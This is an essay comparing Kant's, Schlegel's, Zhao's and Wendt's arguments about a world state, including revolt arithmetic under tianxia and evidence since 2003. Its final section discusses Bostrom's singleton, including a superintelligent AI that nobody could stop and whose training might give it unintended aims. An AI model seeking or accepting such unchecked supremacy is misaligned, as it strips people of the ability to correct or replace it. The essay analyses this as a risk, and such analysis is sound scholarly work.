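In his 1793 essay on theory and practice (8:310), Kant expected constant wars to drive states into a common constitution even against their will. But he added that such a peace might be even more dangerous to freedom, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. In that case, he argued, states should form a federation under laws they had agreed on, without a single head.

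Two years later, he wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a soulless despotism follows, destroys "the seed of good" and finally collapses into anarchy (8:367). People would therefore lose their freedom and eventually their peace.

### Conquest or size?

Kleingeld argues that Kant was warning against a world empire that one state creates by absorbing the others, and that his warning does not apply to a federation that states join willingly. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein similarly reads Kant's remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism.

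Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant was worried about any world state, however it began. Kant accepted that most states had started with violence, and he judged whether a state was despotic by how it was governed, not by its origins. Fang adds that in the eighteenth century "universal monarchy" could mean any supreme power with a claim to intervene in every state's affairs, even if no monarch ruled it.

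The 1795 passage gives Kleingeld some support, because Kant writes there of one power outgrowing the rest. But Kant mentions no conqueror in the 1793 passage, and in both he connects despotism with size, which would be a problem for a huge state even if everyone had joined freely. Fang seems right that Kant feared more than conquest. It doesn't follow that Kant feared a federation just as much, since its members would still make most of their own laws.

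Friedrich Schlegel, later a leading Romantic critic, defended a world republic in his 1796 *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism*. Kant had argued that every state sets a superior over its people. Schlegel replied that people need a superior only because their individual wills sometimes differ from the general will. He considered this a fact of experience, not part of the concept of a state. He could therefore conceive of an international state that had no division between rulers and ruled and did not merge its members into one. It would combine the autonomy of each state with "isonomy", or equal law, for all.

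A state without rulers is conceivable but not much use as a plan, because people disagree and a world republic would sometimes have to overrule them. Schlegel's combination of autonomy and equal law is more useful, and it doesn't depend on everyone agreeing. A world republic could give its members a position similar to Bavaria's, which has its own parliament and runs its own schools but obeys German federal law. That still leaves open how the republic's central government would behave.

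### Why a world government might be harder to reform

Kant called a government despotic when its ruler treats his private will as the will of the public. Fang distinguishes two forms of this. In the first, the same person makes the laws and carries them out, so he can change them whenever they get in his way, and his subjects have no settled law. Separating the two powers prevents this, but the laws may still serve only some of the people, which is the second form. A world state with a well-designed constitution could therefore still become despotic.

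Kant saw this danger in every state, because people need a master to restrain them and the master is only another human being. Yet he expected ordinary states to improve, and Fang thinks this hope rested mainly on public argument. People who can speak freely learn to recognise unjust laws, and a ruler who expects general opposition has a reason to reform. Kant called freedom of speech the "sole palladium", or safeguard, of the people's rights. He had to rely on it heavily because he denied that a constitution could authorise anyone to resist the supreme power.

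According to Fang, this process would work badly in a world state because most people would lose interest in decisions so general and so far from their daily lives. A few intellectuals might still criticise the government, but its rulers would have little to fear from them if the public paid no attention.

Rulers of a world state would also have no competitors. Kant wrote in 1786 that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because states needed wealth to be powerful and people would not produce wealth without some freedom. A government with no rivals could let its subjects become poor and ignorant without risking defeat by another state.

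Fang supports the point about distance with a review of research, which found that people take less part in politics in larger municipalities. But size is not the only influence, since Americans vote in much larger numbers for president than for mayor, presumably because more seems to be at stake. A world government that controlled nuclear materials would also make important decisions. The European Parliament is perhaps a better guide, since it already makes laws for hundreds of millions of people in many countries. About half of the electorate voted in 2024, fewer than usually vote in most members' national elections. People would probably take some interest in a world government, but too little given its power.

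The argument from competition is weaker. Fear of falling behind the West helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to relax Soviet censorship in the 1980s, but North Korea has had powerful enemies for more than seventy years and remains one of the least free countries. Kleingeld points out that, in Kant's own view, war and the threat of war tend to reduce citizens' freedom. A world state would remove that excuse for repression, but its subjects could no longer point to a better government abroad.

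Fang doubts that technology would help, since rulers have more reason than ordinary people to master it and more money to do so. Zhao partly agrees. According to Zarrow, Zhao accepts that new technologies, which would now include AI surveillance, could support a higher level of despotism, and spends more pages on how globalisation might lead to world autocracy than on how it might lead to tianxia.

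### How many armies does a revolt need?

Tianxia avoids the danger that Kleingeld thinks Kant had in mind, because the sub-states keep their own economies, customs and armies rather than being absorbed. The sub-states may overthrow the world government if it betrays justice. Zhao wrote in 2009 that the threat of revolution would keep the centre from becoming oppressive, and that the balance of forces would make a dominating superpower "nearly impossible".

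Under the Zhou ratios, the centre has six divisions, a large sub-state has three, a medium sub-state two and a small sub-state one. If all divisions are equally strong and no one else joins the fighting, a revolt would go as follows.

| Rebels | Rebel divisions | Central divisions | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large sub-state | 3 | 6 | Centre |
| One large and one medium | 5 | 6 | Centre |
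| Two large | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| One large and two medium | 7 | 6 | Rebels |
| Seven small | 7 | 6 | Rebels |

No sub-state can defeat the centre alone, but three of the right sizes can do it together.

In practice, a revolt would be harder than this. Every rebel would lose if it fought alone, so each has a reason to wait for the others to move first. Suppose two large sub-states and a small one conspire against a cruel king. They have seven divisions to his six, but if he bribes one of the large ones to stay at home, the other two have only four. If a large sub-state fought on his side, he would have nine divisions, and the rebels would need ten to outnumber him.

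Yet comparing six divisions with three overstates the king's strength. Zhao mentions several hundred lords. Even if there were only 200, each with one division, together they would have 200 divisions to the king's six. The king's survival must have depended much more on the lords' loyalty, or their failure to agree on a revolt, than on his own army.

The rebels' numbers also don't depend on what they are fighting for. One large sub-state and two medium ones would outnumber the king by seven divisions to six whether they marched because he had murdered their envoys or because they wanted to divide up a neighbour's copper mines. The large sub-state could also reach seven divisions (3 + 2 + 2) without an alliance, by conquering the two medium ones and taking over their armies. It would then be the superpower that Zhao wanted to prevent.

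No other ratio would solve this. If the centre had 12 divisions, more than four large sub-states would have to combine to outnumber it, so the order would be less likely to break up, but a tyrant would be safer. If the centre had only four divisions, one large sub-state and one medium one could remove a good king as easily as a tyrant.

Nuclear weapons would upset the military balance. If the world government made bombs from the nuclear materials that Zhao would let it control, the sub-states' armies would hardly matter. The world government, however large its own army, could not safely punish a sub-state that had secretly kept a few bombs.

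### How the Zhou balance failed

Zhao admits that something like this happened to the Zhou, whose centre was too weak to control the strongest sub-states. According to Zarrow, Zhao also blames the vassals, in his later book, for enriching themselves. The lords were supposed to be too small to threaten the king, but some grew larger. By Zhao's account, the system was in decline for the last five hundred of its eight hundred years.

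Zhao's explanation that the centre was too weak comes from Li Si, the chief minister of the first Qin emperor, who was not a neutral witness. At the Berlin discussion of his book in 2019, Zhao said the emperor first wanted to restore the tianxia system, but Li Si talked him out of it. Li Si argued that a centralised state would cover less ground than a limitless tianxia, but its ruler would have more real power and the lords could not go back to fighting one another.

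The emperor took this advice. His state became notorious for its harshness and collapsed in a series of revolts within fifteen years, much as Kant's remarks about despotism and anarchy would suggest. The next dynasty, the Han, gave some of the land to subordinate kings, seven of whom rebelled in 154 BCE. Neither a weak central government nor a strong one had brought lasting peace. Sun Xiangchen told the Berlin meeting that the Qin and Han emperors had practised despotism in the name of tianxia, which had probably been more despotic in practice than in its ideals.

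### Who decides that a revolution is justified?

Zhao does not say who decides when a world government has betrayed justice and so lost its legitimacy. The Zhou claimed that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate from the Shang, and this became the official view because the Zhou won. Zhao said in Berlin that an early ruler had to confirm the mandate by great achievements. He added that the later warlords failed because they lacked the virtue to win the people's hearts, but nobody could have known that before the fighting. Zhao's design also allows a successful sub-state to become the new centre, which gives an ambitious lord a strong motive to conclude that the king is unjust.

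Kant argued, roughly, that there could be no legal right to resist, because anyone who held it would be the real supreme power and would then need somebody to restrain him. Schlegel proposed a compromise. He thought a constitution could list in advance the cases in which a government has forfeited its power, such as a dictator staying on after his term ends, but could not command a revolution, because its commands lapse once somebody has destroyed it. He also thought revolt was legitimate against an absolute despotism that tried to crush any development towards a republic. In either case, the rebels could set up only a provisional government and had to aim at a new republic.

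A fixed term is a much better test than Zhao's. If a world president must leave office on 31 December and is still giving orders on 1 January, every sub-state knows at the same time that he has broken the rule. That would help seven small sub-states act together, whereas they might argue for years over a general complaint about injustice. A fixed term would not help against a ruler who commits atrocities before it ends. For that case, Schlegel has only his rule about absolute despotism, which is nearly as vague as Zhao's test.

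Schlegel also defended temporary dictatorship, crediting it with many of humanity's greatest political creations. This exception would be reckless in a world state, because no foreign government could help remove a dictator who refused to leave.

### If the system is king, who commands?

Zhao's more recent proposal has no king to overthrow, since "the system itself is king". In his exchange with Debray in *Noema*, he compared it to Switzerland, noting that four language groups live together there under a rotating presidency with so little power that some citizens can't name the president.

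Somebody has to decide what a system's rules mean and send police to enforce them. Debray replied that there can be no unity without a dominating force, and compared the world to an orchestra that needs a conductor. That goes too far, because seven ministers govern Switzerland together and none of them dominates. But Zhao has not described any such council or said how its members would resolve disagreements.

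The Swiss also organised their forces very differently from the Zhou. Until 1848 their cantons were nearly independent and had their own troops. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance, and in 1847 the others defeated it in a war that lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The 1848 constitution created a federal state, and the army now belongs to the federation, whereas under the Zhou ratios cantons such as Zurich and Geneva would have their own divisions.

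The Swiss prevent abuse mainly by voting. If 50,000 citizens sign a petition within a hundred days of a new federal law, the whole country votes on it. The Swiss vote several times a year, which makes Switzerland an awkward model for a philosopher who distrusts elections. Switzerland also has about nine million people and democratic neighbours, so Fang's worries about distance and competition hardly apply to it.

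Fang would see it as a bad sign if people didn't know who governs them, because indifference lets despotism grow. This ignorance does little harm in Switzerland, where anyone who dislikes a law can start collecting signatures for a referendum. Under a world government without referendums, it would be a good reason for alarm.

### Checks that do not require a war

Even if the Zhou balance worked perfectly, it would protect only those who could raise seven divisions. A small sub-state robbed by the centre would be outnumbered six to one if it fought alone. A court could rule in favour of that sub-state, or of a single person, without anyone fighting.

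Courts depend on other people to enforce their judgments. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops drove most of the Cherokee from their homes. A world court would have the same problem if it ruled against a government that had the only army. Letting the sub-states keep some forces would be safer, so the military balance may still be useful as a last resort. But any rebels could then point to the court's judgment, which would make it easier to tell them from plunderers.

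The Zhou design even more clearly lacks a separation of powers. Zhao lets the same world government make the laws, judge disputes and punish offenders. By Kant's definition, a government that both makes the laws and carries them out is despotic, however kind it is. Kindness might even make things worse. In 2009 Zhao wanted the world to be governed on the model of the family, and Kant thought "the greatest despotism thinkable" was a paternal government, which treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them.

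Zhao's later scheme of "smart democracy" does divide power. In Berlin, he said that its two expert committees would be free from government and party control. But they can only veto what the public has chosen, so they could not stop officials who acted without asking the public. Under Jizi's ancient procedure, on which Zhao based the scheme, the state could not undertake any risky venture abroad if either of two divinations was unfavourable, even if the king, the ministers and the people all supported it. Zhao might address the problem by applying this rule to punitive expeditions, so that either committee could stop one.

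People would be more likely to learn that something was wrong through free speech than through any of these checks. Zhao has no principle to protect it, although he conceded in Berlin that the lack of a concept of individual autonomy had brought China many disasters, and agreed that Chinese philosophy should adopt one. But his independent sub-states might help. When the censor in Berlin rejected part of Kant's book on religion, Kant got permission to print it from the university at Jena, in another German state. A critic of the world government could similarly publish in a sub-state that refused to ban what the others had banned, but only if the centre, which supervises the sub-states' political conditions, could not punish that sub-state for refusing.

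A right to leave would be a further safeguard. People could move from one sub-state to another, but it is much less clear whether a sub-state could leave the system. Allowing it to leave would give the world an outside again, which Zhao's theory is meant to abolish, but forbidding it would mean the centre no longer had to worry about losing members. A centre that has to attract members with good terms, as the Zhou did, has a strong reason to behave well while some states are still deciding whether to join, and much less reason once all of them have joined.

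### A problem for every federation

Western federalists have used the same sort of arithmetic as Zhao. In *The Federalist*, No. 46 (1788), James Madison, one of the main architects of the United States Constitution, tried to reassure Americans who feared that the new federal government would oppress them. He estimated that it could maintain an army of no more than 25,000 or 30,000 men, whereas the states' militias had nearly half a million, or at least sixteen men for every federal soldier. In 1861, the southern states' militias supplied many of the first soldiers to fight against the Union.

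The United States later built a national army that no state could defeat, and its citizens now depend on elections, courts and a free press to restrain the government that commands it. A world federation would face the same choice about whether its members should keep enough force to resist a tyrant. If they do, they can also break up the federation. If they don't, their freedom depends on institutions that a determined government may be able to corrupt. Kant's voluntary league avoids this choice by having no central army, but it can't stop a member from starting a war.

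Tianxia therefore meets Kant's objection only if he was afraid of one state absorbing the rest, and any voluntary federation would meet it equally well. If Fang is right about what Kant feared, tianxia has the same problem as every federal world order. Zhao's version is at a further disadvantage because he has said so little about the courts, the separation of powers and the freedom to criticise that a world government would need.

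## How would a world order come about?

Nobody today has the authority to create a world order, so even a well-designed one would need some other way of coming into existence. Kant expected war and trade to push states towards a league. Wendt thinks struggles for recognition and ever more destructive weapons will produce a world state whether or not anyone plans it. Zhao hopes a good order would attract members.

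### Kant's quarrelsome route to peace

Kant thought people have an "unsociable sociability". They need one another's company, but each wants his own way and expects the others to resist. In his 1784 essay on universal history, he argued that this rivalry makes people develop their talents, much as trees in a forest grow tall and straight because they compete for light. It also makes life without law so unpleasant that people accept a state.

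Kant expected something similar to happen to states. Thorpe (2019), in *Kant on the 'Guarantee of Perpetual Peace' and the Ideal of the United Nations*, quotes the passage in which wars, constant arming and finally exhaustion drive states into a federation. He wrote that states could have reasoned their way to joining one "even without much sad experience", but that they would probably need the experience.

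*Kant's Theory of Peace* (Kleingeld, 2006) explains that by the 1790s Kant had added several other pressures. One is that war ruins despots. On Kant's account, Louis XVI's expensive foreign policy used up his money, so he had to ask the French people for more, and in doing so he handed them sovereignty and helped to create a republic. Trade is another pressure, because it gives people a reason to stay on good terms with their customers. Kant also argued that people eventually have to deal with one another because they can live almost anywhere, helped by driftwood that supplies wood in the Arctic and camels that carry them across the Sahara.

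The league also needed a centre. Kant hoped that other states would gather around a powerful and enlightened republic, by which he meant France. But a republic strong enough to hold a league together may also be able to turn it into an empire. French armies were then bringing republican government to their neighbours, and some of the Dutch welcomed them in 1795. Most conquered peoples did not feel liberated, which Kleingeld thinks may have helped to turn Kant towards a voluntary league. In the late 1790s Kant reportedly still hoped that Napoleon would bring perpetual peace. Napoleon crowned himself emperor in 1804, a few months after Kant's death, and went on to conquer much of Europe.

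### What did Kant guarantee?

Peace treaties in Kant's day often named a guarantor, a power that would punish anyone who broke the terms. Kant's league has no superior who could do this, so he named "the great artist nature" as the guarantor. Many scholars, Caranti among them, have read this guarantee as a prediction that perpetual peace will come.

Thorpe argues that Kant wanted only to show that perpetual peace is possible. He relies on an unpublished note in which Kant writes that any throw of a die can be a six, but that nobody could *always* throw a six without some cause. The chance of ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million, and it shrinks with every further throw, so someone who wants sixes forever needs a loaded die. Peace could likewise last a year or two by luck, but perpetual peace needs something that keeps producing it. On Thorpe's reading, republics, international institutions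 and trade would do this, and Kant guarantees only that peace would last if they all existed.

This makes Kant's claim much easier to believe, but it doesn't explain what loads the die. The philosopher Henry Allison, whom Thorpe quotes and partly disagrees with, thinks Kant's answer is that even selfish people are clever enough to design a peaceful order, and their constant quarrels give them a motive to do it. But this motive doesn't guarantee peace, since quarrelling states can also destroy one another. Kant seems to have accepted this. According to Kleingeld, he thought that people can't know progress will happen but may reasonably assume it, so that they don't despair of their duty to work for peace.

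Kleingeld also finds a weakness in the idea that the burdens of war make republics peaceful. These burdens restrain people only if they expect to bear them. Citizens of a powerful country may calculate that they would gain from a war against a weak one, and the politicians who vote for it often come from a different social class from the soldiers who fight it. Democracies have been about as ready to fight non-democracies as non-democracies have been to fight one another.

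### Wendt's argument from weapons and recognition

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, makes a far stronger claim than Kant's. He offers a teleological explanation, one that explains a process by the end towards which it develops. A puppy has no plan to become a dog, but it will become one unless disease or an accident stops it. Wendt thinks the system of states develops in a similar way. He argues that anarchy makes every arrangement short of a world state unstable, so the system can follow many different paths and still end in a world state. His argument does not require a future world state to cause events today.

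He guesses that a world state will emerge within "100–200(?) years", though he says that nothing in the argument depends on the date. It could be quite decentralised. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, provided no country could decide alone to use its army. A finished European Union covering the whole globe would qualify.

The first pressure comes from weapons. A frightened state arms itself, which frightens its neighbours into doing the same. Better technology can win wars, so every state has to copy the leaders or risk defeat. Deudney had treated new weapons mainly as coming from outside the states system. Wendt replies that the system itself keeps producing them, so war between states tends to become more destructive for as long as anarchy lasts.

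He doesn't think this would be enough. Nuclear powers can deter one another, and they may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Hobbes's argument also works better for people who already have a government than for people who need to create one. Whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the rest, and members of the new police force would also need protection from one another.

Wendt therefore adds a second pressure, the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. To recognise someone is to accept that he counts and that you may not treat him however you like. A master wants his slave's recognition but gets little satisfaction from forcing it out of someone whose opinion he despises. The slave has a much stronger complaint, but such relationships can last for centuries because the weak are often afraid or have learnt to expect nothing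 better. Wendt still thinks they break down in the long run.

Nations want recognition too, partly because foreigners may kill people simply for belonging to one. Wendt argues that when two nations accept each other as equals under shared rules, they gradually begin to think of themselves as "we". This change of identity explains how rivals could come to trust a common authority, which the argument from weapons did not. A world state would have to give people and nations equal legal standing, but not all the respect they want. They could still compete without violence for admiration or prestige.

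### Wendt's five stages

Wendt describes five stages on the way to a world state. The stages are more like problems that have to be solved than a timetable, so states might skip one or slip back for a while.

1. In a *system of states*, nobody recognises anybody, and the strong may conquer the weak. A conqueror could unite the world, but his subjects would try to break away unless he treated them as equals, in which case he would have created a world state early. Evenly matched rivals wear each other out until they accept each other's existence, as Wendt thinks European states did in 1648.
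2. In a *society of states*, governments respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars over territory or advantage. Better weapons make these wars more expensive, and people see less reason to die in them when their country's survival is not at stake. They press their leaders to settle disputes in other ways. Wendt leaves open whether this requires democracy.
3. In a *world society*, states have given up war, and foreigners count as well as foreign governments. But nobody has promised to defend a victim if a revolution somewhere brings an aggressive government to power. If A and B are at peace and C threatens B, A has a good reason to help, because otherwise it may soon have C on its border.
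4. Under *collective security*, everyone defends everyone. Each state remains sovereign, however, so it can leave, rearm and decide once more that foreigners don't count.
5. In a *world state*, no member can withdraw its recognition of the others, because a common authority enforces it.

Nations usually define themselves partly against foreigners, and a world state would have none, which might make the last stage unstable too. Wendt suggests that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, as Germany today defines itself partly against the Nazi state. Zhao could use the same answer, because his tianxia would have no foreigners either.

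The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest to believe, because the great powers would have to give up the most. Wendt expects small states to unite against the great powers, and destructive weapons to spread to people those powers have ignored (he mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda). He thinks rational great powers will eventually prefer binding law to a world of growing threats. But they may instead prefer missile defences, sanctions or preventive war, all of which let them keep their sovereignty.

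Wendt also argues for this step on the grounds that recognition nobody can enforce depends on goodwill and so is not really recognition. But he agrees with Hegel that recognition has value only when people give it freely. A friend's respect is worth having partly because no court orders it. Wendt could reply that people can freely agree to bind themselves, as citizens do when they pass a law. That is a fair reply, but it means the great powers have to want the world state before anybody can enforce it.

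A nuclear war could also end the process before it is complete. Wendt admits that outside shocks might break up even a world state, but by his own account anarchy produces the weapons, so a war that destroyed civilisation would come from inside the system. At most, then, he has shown that a world state is inevitable if humanity survives long enough to build it.

### Shannon's objection

The political scientist Vaughn Shannon doubts even that. Shannon opens *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) by remarking that Wendt would add a world state to the certainties of death and taxes. The title refers to constructivism, a school of international relations that Wendt helped to found. Constructivists hold that people's ideas and choices make world politics what it is. Wendt summed this up in 1992 as "anarchy is what states make of it".

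Shannon thinks Wendt has now abandoned that insight. Circumstances shape people, but people can also change their circumstances, so history can move backwards as well as forwards. On this view, a world state is possible but never inevitable. Shannon adds that calling it inevitable distracts from the more useful question of which choices and conditions would bring it about.

Wendt had tried to answer this objection in advance. In 2003 he wrote that people can choose among many routes to a world state, that they can speed up or delay its arrival, and that they are responsible for how well they live in the meantime. He also admitted that faith in a destined end is dangerous, because people have used such faith to justify war on those who reject it. Wendt's reply to Shannon, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), adds that thinking teleologically helps by making people aware of how their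 everyday actions help or hinder the outcome, giving them hope that a world state will come, and encouraging them to believe that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

Shannon's argument is the stronger one. Wendt shows that people would have a choice about how and when a world state comes about, but Shannon was asking whether they could choose not to have one. If a world state will come whatever people decide, they are not really deciding their own fate. Wendt could give up the word "inevitable" without losing much. He advises governments to take part in international institutions now, so that they can get good terms in the coming world constitution. This would be sensible advice even if a world state were only fairly likely.

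### Attraction without missionaries

Zhao (2008), in *Debating China's Future*, considers three "cultures" of international politics that Wendt had distinguished in earlier work, and finds none of them satisfactory. States are enemies in a Hobbesian culture, rivals in a Lockean one and friends in a Kantian one. Zhao describes the Kantian culture as a preference for alliances. This understates it, since Wendt means a system in which all states defend one another. But Wendt would agree that none of the three is satisfactory, because all are forms of anarchy and he argues that none of them can last.

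Wendt expects conflict to push states into a common order, while Zhao hopes that a good order will attract them. Zhao's idea is old in China. Confucius compared a ruler who governs by virtue to the pole star, which stays in place while the other stars turn towards it. On this view, other peoples see that the centre's members are safe and prosperous and ask to join on the same terms, without the centre sending out missionaries. Debray, whose exchange with Zhao was mostly friendly, compares this reliance on influence instead of demands to water, which eventually wears down what is hard.

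Attraction respects Kant's rule that nobody may force a state to join, and people who have chosen an order have a reason to keep it going. Attraction has also worked. In March 1990 East Germans voted for parties that promised quick unification, and in October their country joined West Germany. Ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, nine of them after referendums.

These cases support Zhao less than they seem to. East and West Germans already considered themselves one nation. Poland chose to join the EU, but the EU required it to be a democracy with a market economy and to adopt thousands of pages of European law. A political order that attracts new members can still convert them if it sets conditions for entry.

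### Did attraction work for the Zhou?

The Zhou offered terms only after destroying the Shang army, and the terms did not satisfy everyone. According to the traditional histories, the Zhou king died within a few years, leaving a boy on the throne and the Duke of Zhou as regent. A son of the last Shang king then rebelled with some of the duke's brothers, and the duke spent about three years fighting them. Xunzi wrote that the duke set up 71 states, of which members of the royal clan received 53. If that is even roughly right, the king's relatives ruled most of these states, so it is hard to describe the states as tribes that chose to join.

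Zhao could fairly answer that force removed a tyrant and that good terms then kept the peace much longer than force could have. This is plausible, especially since the Zhou were few in number. But attraction would then explain why an order lasts, and Zhao would still need to explain how one begins.

### The incentive to stay outside

A country may also admire an order and still prefer not to join. Suppose a country loses 3 units a year by joining, through contributions and reduced independence. The order keeps the whole region peaceful, which is worth 4 units a year to every country there, member or not. It also runs a common market worth 5 units a year to each country that can trade in it.

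| | Only members may use the market | Anyone may use the market |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining | 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 | 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 |
| Value of staying outside | 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The country joins if the market is closed to outsiders and stays out if it is open. An order that relies on attraction must therefore keep some of its benefits for members. This is awkward for Zhao, who wants a world without outsiders but would have to start by treating some countries as outsiders.

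Rhode Island was in this position after the other twelve American states had ratified the Constitution. It held out until May 1790, when the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Rhode Island ratified later that month by 34 votes to 32. The Senate had sent no soldiers, but few people in Rhode Island would have said they joined because the new order attracted them.

The largest countries are the hardest to attract because they can protect themselves, have big markets of their own, and would pay a large share of the costs. A small country that stays outside tianxia does little harm, but a system without the United States, China or India would hardly be a world order.

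### Does every federation need a federator?

Debray writes that any federation "must be created by a federator, a central power". He suspects that the federator of tianxia would be China, and that a Chinese peace would simply replace the American one. The German Empire of 1871 is a good example of a federation created by a central power. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, then led the other German states into a union that the Prussian king ruled as emperor.

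Zhao had already asked in the 2008 essay who would underwrite a system that rejects the idea of a "chosen state". He replied only that China would want no more than to be a part of it. His later answer to Debray, that the system itself would be king, concerns who would rule once tianxia existed. It leaves open who would call the first meeting, draft the constitution and pay the early costs.

In the same exchange Zhao hints at a way to do without a federator. He calls his principles "focal points", a term from the American economist Thomas Schelling for a solution that people reach without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having made an arrangement, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. This works when everybody wants to meet and nobody much minds where, but governments care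 a great deal about which constitution they would live under, so a focal point is unlikely to be enough.

Debray's rule is still too strong. In 1901 six British colonies formed the Commonwealth of Australia after their voters had approved a constitution, and no colony dominated the rest. So a group can act as federator, although the Australians already shared a language and a crown, and the British Parliament passed the necessary law. The objection also applies to Kant, whose league was to grow around one powerful republic. Wendt avoids it in theory because his process needs no planner, but in practice somebody would have to write his world constitution too.

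### What has happened since 2003?

Each theory leads to different expectations, so the two decades since Wendt's article offer a first test.

| | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | War becomes rarer where republics, trade and common institutions spread together | Wars among countries that have all three |
| Wendt | Setbacks are temporary, and costly wars and new weapons lead states to accept binding law | Great powers go on refusing binding law as the dangers grow |
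| Zhao | Countries join an order that shares its gains and leaves their values alone | Countries that could join such an order prefer to stay out |

War has become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard count, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its figures begin in 1946. Most were civil wars. This rise is evidence against steady progress towards peace, but not against the theories of Kant and Wendt, who both expected a great deal of war along the way.

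Kant's theory has held up fairly well over the period. No two established democracies have fought a war with each other since 2003, and the invasion of Iraq that year, in which the United States and Britain attacked a much weaker dictatorship, fits Kleingeld's warning. Trade on its own has been a poor safeguard against war. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021, but the prospect of losing its best customers did not stop it from invading Ukraine in February 2022. Kant could reply that he also required republics, but these are not spreading. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

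The invasion did enlarge a league of mostly republican states, with Finland joining NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Česnakas (2022), in *The Collective Imagination and the Limitations for the Tianxia to Replace the Westphalian World Order*, observes that smaller states often accept a stronger partner's leadership in return for security or economic benefits. Kant and Wendt would both have expected this enlargement, but fear of Russia can't bring Russia into the league. An alliance that grows because of an outside threat doesn't show how a league could come to include the whole world.

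The evidence for Wendt's theory is mixed. In September 2022 Russia announced that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, a kind of conquest that belongs to his first stage. The next month 143 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution rejecting the annexations, and only five voted against it. Most governments evidently still accept the rule against conquest that marks his second stage.

States have made much less progress towards binding law. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. North Korea, one of Wendt's examples, tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States responded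 with sanctions and later with summit meetings, but it didn't offer to put its own forces under a common authority. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

Wendt can reply that 23 years is a short time in a process that may take 200, and that any setback will eventually be followed by greater progress. He could say this whatever happened, which makes the theory hard to test. He does suggest some relevant evidence, above all the long-term trend in the number of political communities. That number has fallen from 600,000 in 1000 BCE, by one estimate, to about 200 today.

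This trend is impressive, but it doesn't show that the number will fall to one, and it has recently reversed. The United Nations had 51 members when it began, 191 in 2003 and 193 after South Sudan joined in 2011. Wendt regards new nations as a step forward, because he thinks people need recognition of their own before they will share a larger identity. Estonia fits this view very well, since it left the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the EU in 2004. South Sudan, which was in civil war by the end of 2013, does not fit it yet.

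Nobody has tried to set up Zhao's tianxia, so the evidence about it is indirect. Česnakas argues that people still prefer sovereignty. Very few states have merged since 1945, many new ones have appeared, Britain left the EU, and Ukrainians have fought to keep their independence. Zhao took the Covid-19 pandemic as a perfect illustration of his theory, because nobody is safe from a contagious disease until everybody is. Česnakas points out that governments competed for medical supplies even though they knew they depended on one another.

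Česnakas also thinks that tianxia would be harder to establish than the present order was. European states imposed sovereignty on regions that had little contact with one another, whereas tianxia would have to replace an order that already covers the world. People seldom give up such an order until it has clearly failed and they agree on a replacement. He also cites a Chinese military academy's count of 3,756 wars in China between 770 BCE and 1912, or about 1.4 a year. Zhao can fairly object that the count starts just after the centuries he admires most. Even so, it is evidence that a shared belief in all under heaven did not keep the peace.

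The EU provides the best evidence from this period on whether a union can grow by attraction, and that evidence is mixed. Britain's departure shows that members may decide the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. But no other member has left, and Ukraine and Moldova applied to join within days of the Russian invasion. They wanted protection and access to a rich market, and they were willing to change their laws to get them. People in poor or threatened countries do seem ready to give up some sovereignty for such benefits. The EU could offer them because its six founding states had spent decades building a union that others wanted to join. So far, no group of states has begun to build a similar union for the world.

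## How do world-state arguments return in proposals for controlling AI?

The European Union took decades to build, and Wendt allows up to two centuries for a world state. Many people who worry about advanced AI think there is much less time. Some of them have revived the argument that only an authority above states can control a dangerous technology. They also raise a new possibility that the technology could help someone create such an authority or become one itself.

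### A single agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for such an authority, "singleton". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

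Unlike Wendt's world state, which needs a monopoly on the *legitimate* use of force, a singleton need not be legitimate or even be a government. But it must be secure, so a world government would not count as one if independent space colonies could challenge it. The Zhou king was not a singleton either, since the combined armies of a few of his lords could outnumber his own.

A democratic world republic could be a singleton and still leave people to pursue their own aims. A world dictatorship could also be one, as could a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) that nobody could stop from carrying out its plans. Bostrom suggests that such a machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life and enforce only a few background rules, such as those that keep people safe. He also counts a moral code as a singleton, provided that its followers favour one another so strongly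 that everyone else has an interest in joining them. That case is close to Zhao's idea of a system that is its own king.

Kant's problem is that people need a master, but the master can only be another human being. A machine might avoid part of this problem because it would have no family to enrich, but somebody would still have to choose its aims. If they chose badly, or if its training gave it aims they did not intend, nobody could replace it.

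Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. One of his reasons is that political units have long been growing, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states. Wendt relies on much the same trend, but the trend does not show that the number of units will fall to one. Bostrom also expects better surveillance and lie detection to make power easier to keep, though encryption may make it harder. A catastrophe could build public support for a singleton, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

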